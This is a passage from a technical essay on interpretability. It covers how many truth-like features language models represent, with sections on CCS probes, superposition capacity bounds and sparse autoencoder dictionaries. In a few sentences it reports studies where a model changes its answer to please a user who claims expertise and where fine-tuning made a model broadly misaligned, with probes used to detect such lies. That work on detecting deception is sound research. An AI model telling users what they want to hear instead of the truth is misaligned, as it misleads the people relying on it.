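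Counting distinct features requires a threshold for how much two probes can disagree and still count as the same feature, and the grouping can be ambiguous. If probes A and B disagree on 4% of inputs, and B and C disagree on another 4%, A and C may disagree on 8%. In that case, with a threshold of 5%, B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. It seems best to report the count at several thresholds.

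### Why dimensions and features are different numbers

One feature can occupy many dimensions, as the noisy copies show. Conversely, a few features can produce infinitely many consistent probes, because any weighted sum of consistent probes is also consistent. If the scores u and v both change sign between the two halves of every pair, so does au + bv for any weights a and b. Two consistent directions therefore span a plane of consistent probes.

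These mixtures are much less varied as classifiers. If truth, t, and human opinion, h, take the values 1 and −1, then at + bh has the same sign as whichever term is larger in absolute value. So unless the two weights are equal in size, every mixture sorts the inputs either by truth or by human opinion, possibly with "true" and "false" swapped.

With three features, a mixture can also act as a majority vote. The sum of the three has the sign that at least two of them share, so it may not match any single feature on every input. Any feature's sign can also be reversed before summing, which gives four votes in addition to the three features. This number grows quickly with the number of features if every combination of values occurs.

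| Features | Bits to choose a feature | Linear classifiers, ignoring sign | Bits to choose a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 52 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 941 | 9.9 |

### The dispute over the remaining bits

Burns imagined needing 1 to 3 bits to choose the model's belief from the list of candidates. Roger argued for at least 20 bits, noting that combinations of his 20 directions were often good candidates too. If each direction can have a weight of 0 or 1, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits. He reported that a combination of two probes had low loss and high accuracy once he adjusted its scale and offset, but he did not publish those experiments.

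The figure of 20 bits depends on which weights are allowed. If each weight could also be 0.5, the same 20 directions would need about 32 bits, even though the model hadn't changed. The bits measure how precisely a researcher specifies a direction. If all 20 directions carry copies of one feature, the combinations with a useful signal sort the inputs in nearly the same way, so choosing between them makes little difference.

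If the 20 directions carried 20 different features, Roger's concern would be more serious, since even five features allow 941 classifiers, as the table above shows. But choosing among the 20 features themselves would take only log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so Burns's estimate is reasonable if a further rule can exclude the mixtures.

One such rule is that a feature should take only two values. Suppose that k features each take the values 1 and −1, and that every combination of values occurs in the data. Let

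g = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

and require g to be 1 or −1 on every input.

If two inputs differ only in f₁, their values of g differ by 2|w₁|. Each value of g is 1 or −1, so the difference must be 0 or 2, and w₁ must be 0, 1 or −1. The same reasoning applies to every other weight.

Now suppose that w₁ and w₂ are both non-zero. Then w₁f₁ and w₂f₂ both equal 1 on some input, and both equal −1 on another input where all the other features are unchanged. The values of g on these two inputs differ by 4, which is impossible. So only one weight can be non-zero, and g must be one of the original features or its negative.

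This rule adds the information that was missing when the eigenproblem returned the mixtures t + h and t − h. A researcher could search the plane spanned by these mixtures for directions whose scores take only two values, for example by minimising the average of (g² − 1)².

Several things can break the argument in practice:

- Some combinations of values may never occur. If truth and human opinion always agree in the dataset, their average also takes only the values 1 and −1. Three features that never all agree have a sum that is always 1 or −1, so their majority vote passes as a fourth feature.
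- Noise can hide the two values. Suppose truth and human opinion agree on 90% of inputs and each carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the best scaling, the average of (g² − 1)² is 0.04 for either feature and 0.12 for their equal mixture. If the noise is 0.3, it is 0.24 for either feature and 0.22 for the mixture, so the search would prefer the mixture. On a dataset where they agree on only half of inputs, the mixture's value rises to 0.54.
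- The network may represent degrees of confidence. A belief that is uncertain on hard questions should have intermediate values there, and the rule would penalise it for that.
- CCS does not impose the rule on scores. The mixture 10(2t + h) has scores of 30, 10, −10 and −30, but the logistic function turns them all into probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so the loss is nearly zero.

### When to stop searching

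A fixed limit on the held-out loss, such as 0.20 (the loss of the best constant output), is a simple stopping rule, but it is too loose to exclude mixtures of features. When truth and human opinion are independent, a probe that weights them equally can reach a loss close to 0.125 by giving confident, correct probabilities when they agree and 0.5 to both texts when they don't.

Shuffled pairs give a better idea of what chance can produce. The researcher matches each "Yes" text with the "No" text of another random question from the same dataset, with the same wording. This preserves the average and variance of each half but removes the contradiction within each pair. The researcher then repeats the whole search on the shuffled data, with the same earlier directions removed, the same penalty and the same number of random starts.

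The researcher can run perhaps 100 shuffled searches and accept a new probe only if its held-out loss is lower than in 95% of them. Training loss would be useless because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred shuffled pairs almost perfectly. On held-out shuffled pairs, a confident probe would have an average loss of about 0.75, since it would often give both halves of a pair the same value. If the search stops at the first failure, a 5% error rate should add only about 0.05 false features on average.

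The same shuffling can set a cut-off for eigenvalues. The researcher records the largest eigenvalue of the difference form in each shuffled dataset, then counts only the eigenvalues from the unshuffled data that exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima.

A noisy copy of an earlier feature would pass the shuffling test, because it is consistent on real pairs, so each new probe also has to pass the test of functional distinctness. After one search returns a copy, the next may still find something new, so a researcher might continue until ten searches in a row have returned only copies, mixtures or failures.

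### Estimating how many features the search has missed

Repeated random starts can also give a rough estimate of what remains to be found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One of their formulas, Chao1, uses the species seen only once or twice:

estimated total = D + f₁²/(2f₂)

Here D is the number of different species seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For features, each random start counts as a sighting. Suppose many starts return 12 distinct features, of which 4 appear once and 2 appear twice. The estimate is 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16, which suggests there are at least four more features to find. Chao1 comes from ecology, and there seems to be no published test of it on the features of a network.

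The formula uses the numbers of features seen exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂) to estimate how many were never seen. Suppose the number of times feature i turns up follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. The expected number of features never seen is then Σe^(−λᵢ), and the expected values of f₁ and f₂ are Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected number never seen is at least E[f₁]²/(2E[f₂]). The two are equal if all features are equally easy to find. Otherwise, the formula tends to give too low an estimate.

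This reasoning assumes that the starts are independent and that a given feature is equally likely to be found at every start. Recursive CCS and any search with a decorrelation penalty violate these assumptions because they steer later starts away from features already found, so Chao1 requires ordinary restarts.

A more serious problem is that some features may have no chance of appearing. On datasets where CCS worked well, Roger's restarts all found roughly the same direction. The Chao1 estimate would then be one feature, even if the activations also contained a less prominent one that CCS never selects. Varying the questions as well as the random start might help, because different features are prominent on different questions.

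Counts this small give only a rough estimate, which is also sensitive to mistakes in grouping. If noise made two repeat finds look like new features, D would increase to 14 and f₁ to 6, and the estimate would rise from 16 to 23. A version of the formula designed to reduce bias in small samples, D + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), gives 14 for the original example.

The closest parallel is *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which compared dictionaries trained from different random starts. Some entries, called orphans, had no close match in another dictionary. Many orphans were still interpretable, so a single run missed meaningful features. The paper also measured how the number of entries unique to one dictionary changed as runs were added, which is close to the data Chao1 requires.

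### Evidence from different kinds of truth

No study seems to have counted truth-like features by searching without labels and then testing which of the features found are functionally distinct. Most of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 consists of direction counts obtained with labels.

Bürger and colleagues found two main directions, one for truth and one that reverses for negated statements. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for up to five orthogonal directions that control how a model judges simple factual statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They trained the directions so that adding one made the model answer "Yes" to a false statement and ablating it made the model answer "No" to a true one. An extra loss term limited changes to the model's answers to unrelated instructions.

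The directions define a cone, which contains every mixture of them with no negative weights. Yu and colleagues tested 64 random mixtures from each cone. The table gives the average percentage of answers that switched.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
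| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models have at least five directions with this effect, and Yu and colleagues tried no more than five. But they trained every direction to have the same effect, so if we count features by their effects, these directions are one feature, like the 800 vectors for writing code. A direction that only makes the word "Yes" more likely could also meet both training goals.

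*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions in five models. No two had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value. The direction from the science questions still improved accuracy on the misconceptions by 12.9 percentage points in Gemma, 8.6 in Llama and 4.8 in Qwen, so nearly orthogonal directions can share useful information. Counting by angle would suggest almost one feature per task, without accounting for this shared information.

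*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) provides stronger evidence of separate features because it tested the probes' performance. Probes trained on a mixture of all tasks except one performed much worse on the task left out. Restricting a probe to combinations of the directions from the six other tasks gave similarly poor results.

Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred much better between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama 3.3 70B. The exceptions involved a conflict between truth and what the user wanted. In one test, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and probes trained on ordinary statements detected these lies poorly. In another, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on those examples had an AUROC of about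 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

A test of functional distinctness needs these kinds of input. They suggest at least one feature besides ordinary truth, related to what the user expects or wants to hear. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the model also represents something they share. Ying and colleagues estimated how widely each truth direction was shared across domains, and most of the estimated capacity went to directions shared by three to six domains. This result fits neither a single truth feature nor a separate one for each domain.

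The count may also change with the model's training, the layer and the style of prompt, so it applies only to the combination that was tested. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on ordinary truth detected the lies told to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions and later layers for reasoning, and that an instruction to judge correctness changes them.

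### Evidence from different points of view

The case for at least two truth-like features is clearest when a character's belief differs from reality. Zhu and colleagues used stories that cover all four combinations of the character's view and the observer's view, as the argument about two-valued features requires. They trained a separate probe for each view, as well as probes to identify the combination. Probes on some attention heads in the middle layers identified the combination with reasonable accuracy, so a single head could carry information about both views at once.

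Playing a character seems to leave a model's representation of truth mostly intact. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, and it adopted the right identity in 98% of checks. They scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. This fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods that a figure would have believed by only 0.05. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical evils by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, so that the old and new directions had a cosine of about 0.58. A list of features found before such training may therefore be out of date.

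A model may not need to store a separate answer for every point of view. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked for either Anna's belief or the real colour. In versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, they found a small group of directions that held the colour. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% as much effect. Directions trained on reality also changed the answer about her belief.

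Separate directions in the activations at the end of the question determined whether the model reported the object's real colour or the colour Anna believed it to be. When Steele and colleagues copied in the "belief" component from a text about another object, the answer switched in every test from the real colour to the one Anna believed, and never to the other object's colour. The components for belief and reality were nearly orthogonal, and neither could produce much of the other's effect. In OLMo-2, removing the belief component reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect.

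A count based on probes could miss this arrangement. At the colour word, a linear probe perfectly classified whether the colour came from the belief or from reality, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. But the directions that controlled the colour of the answer did not distinguish the two cases. The model seemed to select between belief and reality later, at the question.

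These experiments used colours in a few sentence patterns instead of true and false statements, so they don't directly count truth-like features. They do fit Burns's guess that a model has little use for constantly representing what each particular person thinks. A model may be able to work out many more points of view when prompted. One model used the same directions for the colour in questions about what one character thinks another believes as in questions about a single character's belief. In a separate test, a 14-billion-parameter model had a distinct component for selecting the answer to such nested questions.

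## How many features a layer could hold

Truth-like features are only a few of the properties that a layer might represent. The total it could represent depends on whether the features must be stored, read with linear probes or used in computation, because each of these takes a different amount of room.

A layer with d dimensions can represent up to d features completely separately if their directions are at right angles. In superposition, the layer represents more than d features, so some of their directions have to overlap.

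### Nearly orthogonal directions

The number of directions that fit depends on how much overlap is allowed. Suppose we build n vectors by setting each entry to 1/√d or −1/√d with a coin flip. Every vector has length one, and the cosine between any two is an average of d random signs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to fall from zero:

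P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²d/2)

There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of vectors, so the chance that any pair reaches ε is less than n² exp(−ε²d/2). This is at most 1 as long as n is no larger than

n ≈ exp(ε²d/4)

At least one set of coin flips must then keep every cosine below ε.

| Dimensions, d | Cosines below 0.1 | Cosines below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8,192 | 780 million | 4 × 10³⁵ |

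The formula gives a lower bound on the number of directions that fit, and doubling d squares this bound. The bound can be far too low. For cosines below 0.05 and d = 4,096, it is only 13, although 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions exist. A theorem by Alon (2003), which Garg and colleagues also use, gives an upper bound that is also exponential in d, so the formula's growth rate is roughly right.

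The overlaps also cannot all be arbitrarily small. By the Welch bound, once n is much larger than d, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 1/√d or more in absolute value. For d = 4,096, that is 0.016.

### Interference between active features

These numbers overstate what a network could use, because several features are usually active at once. Let the activations be a sum of directions w, each multiplied by the value f of its feature. Projecting them onto w₁ gives

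w₁·a = f₁ + f₂(w₂·w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ·w₁)

Everything after f₁ is interference. With random directions, each cosine is typically about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. If k other features are each active with a value of 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically about √(k/d) in size. For d = 4,096 and k = 64, this is 0.125.

A layer with many features has many chances for error, even when the typical interference is this small compared with a signal of 1. Suppose a feature counts as active when its reading is above 0.5. With k = 64, an inactive feature passes this threshold when its interference is more than four times the typical size, which happens about once in 32,000 readings. The table gives the average number of inactive features that would look active on a single input.

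| Active features, k | Typical interference | 28,000 features | 1 million features | 6 × 10¹⁷ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 380 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 32 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 256 | 0.25 | 640 | 23,000 | 1 × 10¹⁶ |

So the layer has room for 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly orthogonal directions, but with 64 features active, the readings would be useless.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives a condition for reading all n features correctly on a typical input. Let t be the largest acceptable error in a reading and δ the acceptable chance that any reading exceeds it. Without other noise, it is enough that

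d ≥ (2k/t²) ln(2n/δ)

For d = 4,096, t = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this allows about 4 × 10¹¹ features when 16 are active. When 64 are active, it allows only 15, fewer than the number active, so it guarantees nothing. The number of features still grows exponentially, but with d/k instead of d. Vompa's simulations support the analysis, though they used random directions rather than those of a trained network.

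### Linear and nonlinear reading

A linear probe reads each feature separately. A nonlinear method can do better by using the fact that few features are active. One such method, basis pursuit, considers every set of feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Compressed sensing, the theory behind this method, shows that with suitable directions it recovers every combination of up to k active features exactly if

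d ≥ C k log(n/k)

where C is a constant. The right-hand side is roughly proportional to the information needed to specify which features are active. Picking out 64 active features from a million takes about 980 bits.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need many more dimensions to give a similar guarantee. In the worst case, the k active features all shift a probe's reading in the same direction, so their interference adds up instead of cancelling. The total stays below t if every cosine is smaller than t/k. Setting ε = t/k in the formula for random vectors gives d = 4k² ln(n)/t², which grows with the square of k. Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement of directions and linear probes can do much better, since d must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(n/k).

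| Method | Inputs covered | Dimensions for 1 million features, 64 active |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | every combination | about 620 times a constant |
| Linear probes, t = 0.5 | typical, with a 1% failure rate | about 9,800 |
| Linear probes, t = 0.5 | every combination | about 905,000 |

The numbers of dimensions given for linear probes are certain to be enough. A language model can probably tolerate occasional errors, so the requirement for typical inputs seems more relevant. But that requirement assumes random directions, and features that often occur together may interfere more than random directions would.

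Adding an offset and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much. If the function always rises with its input, as the logistic function does, it can't change which of two texts gets the higher score. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle recover features nonlinearly themselves. A network could therefore store features too densely for linear probes to read, and a search with CCS would miss them.

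Garg and colleagues also show that features can be readable without having nearly orthogonal directions, as long as each feature's probe overlaps little with the other features' directions. Suppose we start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add one long vector to every direction and another long vector to every probe, where the second vector is nearly orthogonal to everything else. The features' directions are now almost parallel, but each probe still responds almost only to its own feature. If all the vectors have a length close to one, this arrangement is impossible, and the features' directions have to be nearly orthogonal.

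Directions learned from a real network can overlap more than they need to. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and found that its directions overlapped more without an orthogonality penalty than with one. After they adapted the language model to the autoencoder, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between penalty strengths.

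### Sparsity in toy models

The bounds above show what a well-chosen arrangement can achieve, but training may not produce one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values, x, into fewer numbers and rebuild it. Each network's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W holds the features' directions, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

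Sparsity matters because features that are rarely active together can share a dimension with little error. For example, a network might have only one dimension for two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It could store one feature and always output zero for the other, which gives an average squared error of p. Or it could store the difference f₁ − f₂, reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02 if p is 0.1, and from 0.01 to 0.0002 if p is 0.01.

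*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to compare ways of reading the features. The best linear estimate explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the estimate explains 99% when p is 0.01. A poor linear reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues gave the features unequal importance in the experiment mentioned earlier, which had five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Any two of those five directions have a cosine of 0.31 or −0.81, so they are far from orthogonal, but ReLU removes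 the negative interference.

ReLU can't correct every error caused by overlapping feature directions. It recovers any single active feature exactly when three directions are 120° apart. But if all three features are active with equal values, they cancel out, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

A trained network may also leave some features out. *Toy Models of Superposition* varied the importance of features, but *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives them all equal importance and finds that the best solution may still omit some. In this partial representation, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, but not all of them. Whether representation is partial or full depends on the data and the number of dimensions.

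### Computing with features

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. For example, it might combine "the text is in French" and "the text is about food" into a feature that is active only when both are. Giving each pair of 1,000 features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use each neuron to detect many pairs of features. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features and set its offset so that it responds only when at least two of them are active. To check whether two particular features are both active, they average the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but averaging keeps the resulting error small if few features are active.

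One of their theorems shows that roughly √n neurons are enough to compute every pair of n features, even when the inputs are in superposition. This ignores logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. For a simpler version in which each input feature has its own entry, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons needed grows with the number of features, but doesn't give a practical estimate for any real network.

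Errors also build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the errors after each computation. With these added layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives an upper limit by counting the information in the weights. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of M pairs when only its weights are changed. The same M pairs can appear in M! different orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(M!) bits, or roughly M log₂ M. For a million outputs, log₂(M!) is about 18.5 million bits. A matrix connecting two layers of 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million weights, so it would be too small if each weight held one bit.

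With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, a network of width d can therefore compute at most about d²/log d features. For d = 4,096, that is about 2 million, ignoring an unknown constant factor. A slightly weaker limit applies when the order doesn't matter. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit when at most two input features are active. It needs about √M log M neurons to compute M features and makes no errors, so errors don't build up when copies follow one another. Allowing more active features makes the construction much larger.

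This limit applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs, and a particular function may need much less. The √n result of Hänni and colleagues doesn't break the limit, even though it produces about n²/2 outputs with far fewer neurons. Computing every pair is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why the constructions for deep networks reach different capacities, d^1.5 for Hänni and colleagues and nearly d² for Adler and Shavit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the gap to how each stage passes its results to the next, since Adler and Shavit round theirs to exact values. Shi and colleagues argue that exactness alone can't explain the gap, because any reading with an error below one half becomes exact after rounding. They note that the tasks also differ.

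It is also uncertain whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review experiments on this question. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a baseline that handled 50 perfectly and dropped the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up also added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network without it, and under squared error the network handled only half of the features. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes dropping a feature more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all of them about equally well.

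### Why capacity doesn't give the number in use

None of these bounds determines how many features a trained network uses. They take the number of active features, k, as given, and the table of false alarms shows how much k matters. But measuring k in a real network requires knowing what its features are.

The bounds also assume a simplified picture of activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions for the image model DINOv2. Their paper, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, defines this picture by three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, all the directions are nearly orthogonal, and only a few are active at once. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models also represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, so a feature isn't always a single direction.

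Testing many properties with probes wouldn't settle how many features a layer could hold either. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, a linear probe can detect whether both features in any given pair of input features are present. With 1,000 input features, probes could therefore find about half a million "features" in an untrained layer.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties are also weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons appeared even though there were enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. Several features had started out on the same neuron because of the random initial weights, and training did not separate them.

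Even with perfect access to the activations, the total number of features is well defined only under certain conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a network's activations have one most natural dictionary. If the data contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations, any other efficient dictionary must use at least twice as many active features to describe some inputs. Whether a real network meets these conditions depends on its activations and can't be calculated from d alone.

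## How many features dictionary learning finds

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations to look for all the features the layer represents. This requires no labels or consistency constraint and returns thousands of candidate features at once. People can easily mistake the number of candidates for the number of features in the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

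A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations, a, into a longer list, z, which has one number for each entry in a dictionary. The decoder then uses z to rebuild the activations:

z = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one dictionary entry, and the matching number in z is the strength with which that entry is active. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises the average over many tokens of

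L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes activating many entries, so most of z ends up at zero. A newer version, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest entries in z.

The researcher chooses m, the number of entries, before training starts, so a dictionary with 16,384 entries is no evidence that the layer has 16,384 features. The number of entries still in use after training does not reliably show the right size either, because researchers often add a term to the loss that revives dead entries, which are those that are never active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treat an entry as dead after 20 inactive batches and then train it to rebuild whatever the active entries have missed.

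### Turning dictionaries into an estimate

Since one dictionary can't supply a count, a researcher has to compare many. The following procedure combines checks from several studies.

1. Train dictionaries of several widths, each twice as wide as the last, with the same text and sparsity setting. Repeat each width with many random seeds.
2. Discard the entries that are never active on held-out text.
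3. Pool the entries from all runs of one width and remove duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues go through the pool in order and keep an entry only if its cosine with every entry already kept is below 0.7.
4. Record the share of runs in which each remaining entry has a close match, and keep those that reappear in at least 95% of them.
5. Compare each width with the one below it. An entry is new if adding it to the smaller dictionary reduces the error.
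6. Run the same steps on a copy of the network with random weights.
7. Plot the number of new, recurring entries found so far against the width. A plateau would be an estimate of the number of features, provided that the dictionaries also rebuild the activations almost completely.

Step 4 needs many seeds because an entry that reappears in 80% of runs still has a 41% chance of reappearing in all four runs if only four are done. Step 6 is necessary because entries can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, a language model's descriptions of the entries could still predict where they were active, but the share of entries that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply.

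### What a larger dictionary adds

Larger dictionaries contain both new features and features that overlap with those in smaller dictionaries, which makes counting them difficult. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in error. Entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every entry in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so they carried new information. More similar entries tended to increase it, because the combined dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

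By this test, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest dictionary had no entry. Where this entry was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The other 879 entries mostly captured the same information as the smallest dictionary's 768.

Some of this overlap comes from feature splitting, in which one broad entry becomes several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues give an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found an entry for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, this entry split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

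A single entry can also represent a combination of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary needs six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. If both have a value of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A larger dictionary can give "blue square" its own entry, along the diagonal between the two directions. That entry has a value of √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ with no increase in error. The loss is therefore lower with nine entries for combinations than with six for simple features. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would be lower with 100 entries than with 20.

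Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries. It described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 entries. A direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a direction's parts picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so combinations account for much but not all of the larger dictionary.

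The same saving in the penalty causes absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of a general one. A dictionary might have an entry for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" entry also includes the component for starting with L, the general entry can stay inactive on that word. The general entry then represents "starts with L, except in lion". The exceptions may differ between dictionaries, which makes the entry's counterparts in other dictionaries harder to recognise.

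More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 4.1% with 5 million tokens, 2.1% with 50 million and 5.3% with 500 million.

### Rare features and unexplained activation

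New features keep appearing in larger dictionaries partly because rare features contribute so little to the loss. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, leaving it out increases the unexplained variance by only 0.001 percentage points. When the number of entries is limited, training will often reduce the loss more by splitting a common feature more finely. In an early example, Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and, according to Leask and colleagues, found that a larger dictionary had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

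No dictionary in these studies explains all of the variance. The dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained with different sparsity rules on one layer of GPT-2 explained 83% to 90% of it, and the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues explained just over 88%. An unexplained 10% of the variance could contain 10,000 features as rare as the one above. It could also be noise, or small errors in features that the dictionary already contains, and its size alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

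### Different runs, different entries

Dictionaries of the same width also differ if they start from different random weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured the overlap between two dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired up the entries to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

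In the small language model Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 entries shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty than for those trained with TopK. Earlier work had found more than 90% agreement in GPT-2, but it used the sparsity penalty and smaller dictionaries.

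Adding more runs completes the list slowly. After nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical run still had no match in any other. Nine runs would therefore give about 100,000 entries that appeared only once, three times the size of each dictionary, and an estimator such as Chao1 would raise the total further to account for entries not yet seen. One of the interpretable entries without a match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The entry paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

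Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser test on more runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted an entry as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, while 8% to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

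The unstable entries matter less to the network's output. Removing them did less damage than removing stable entries, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor". Stable entries more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to".

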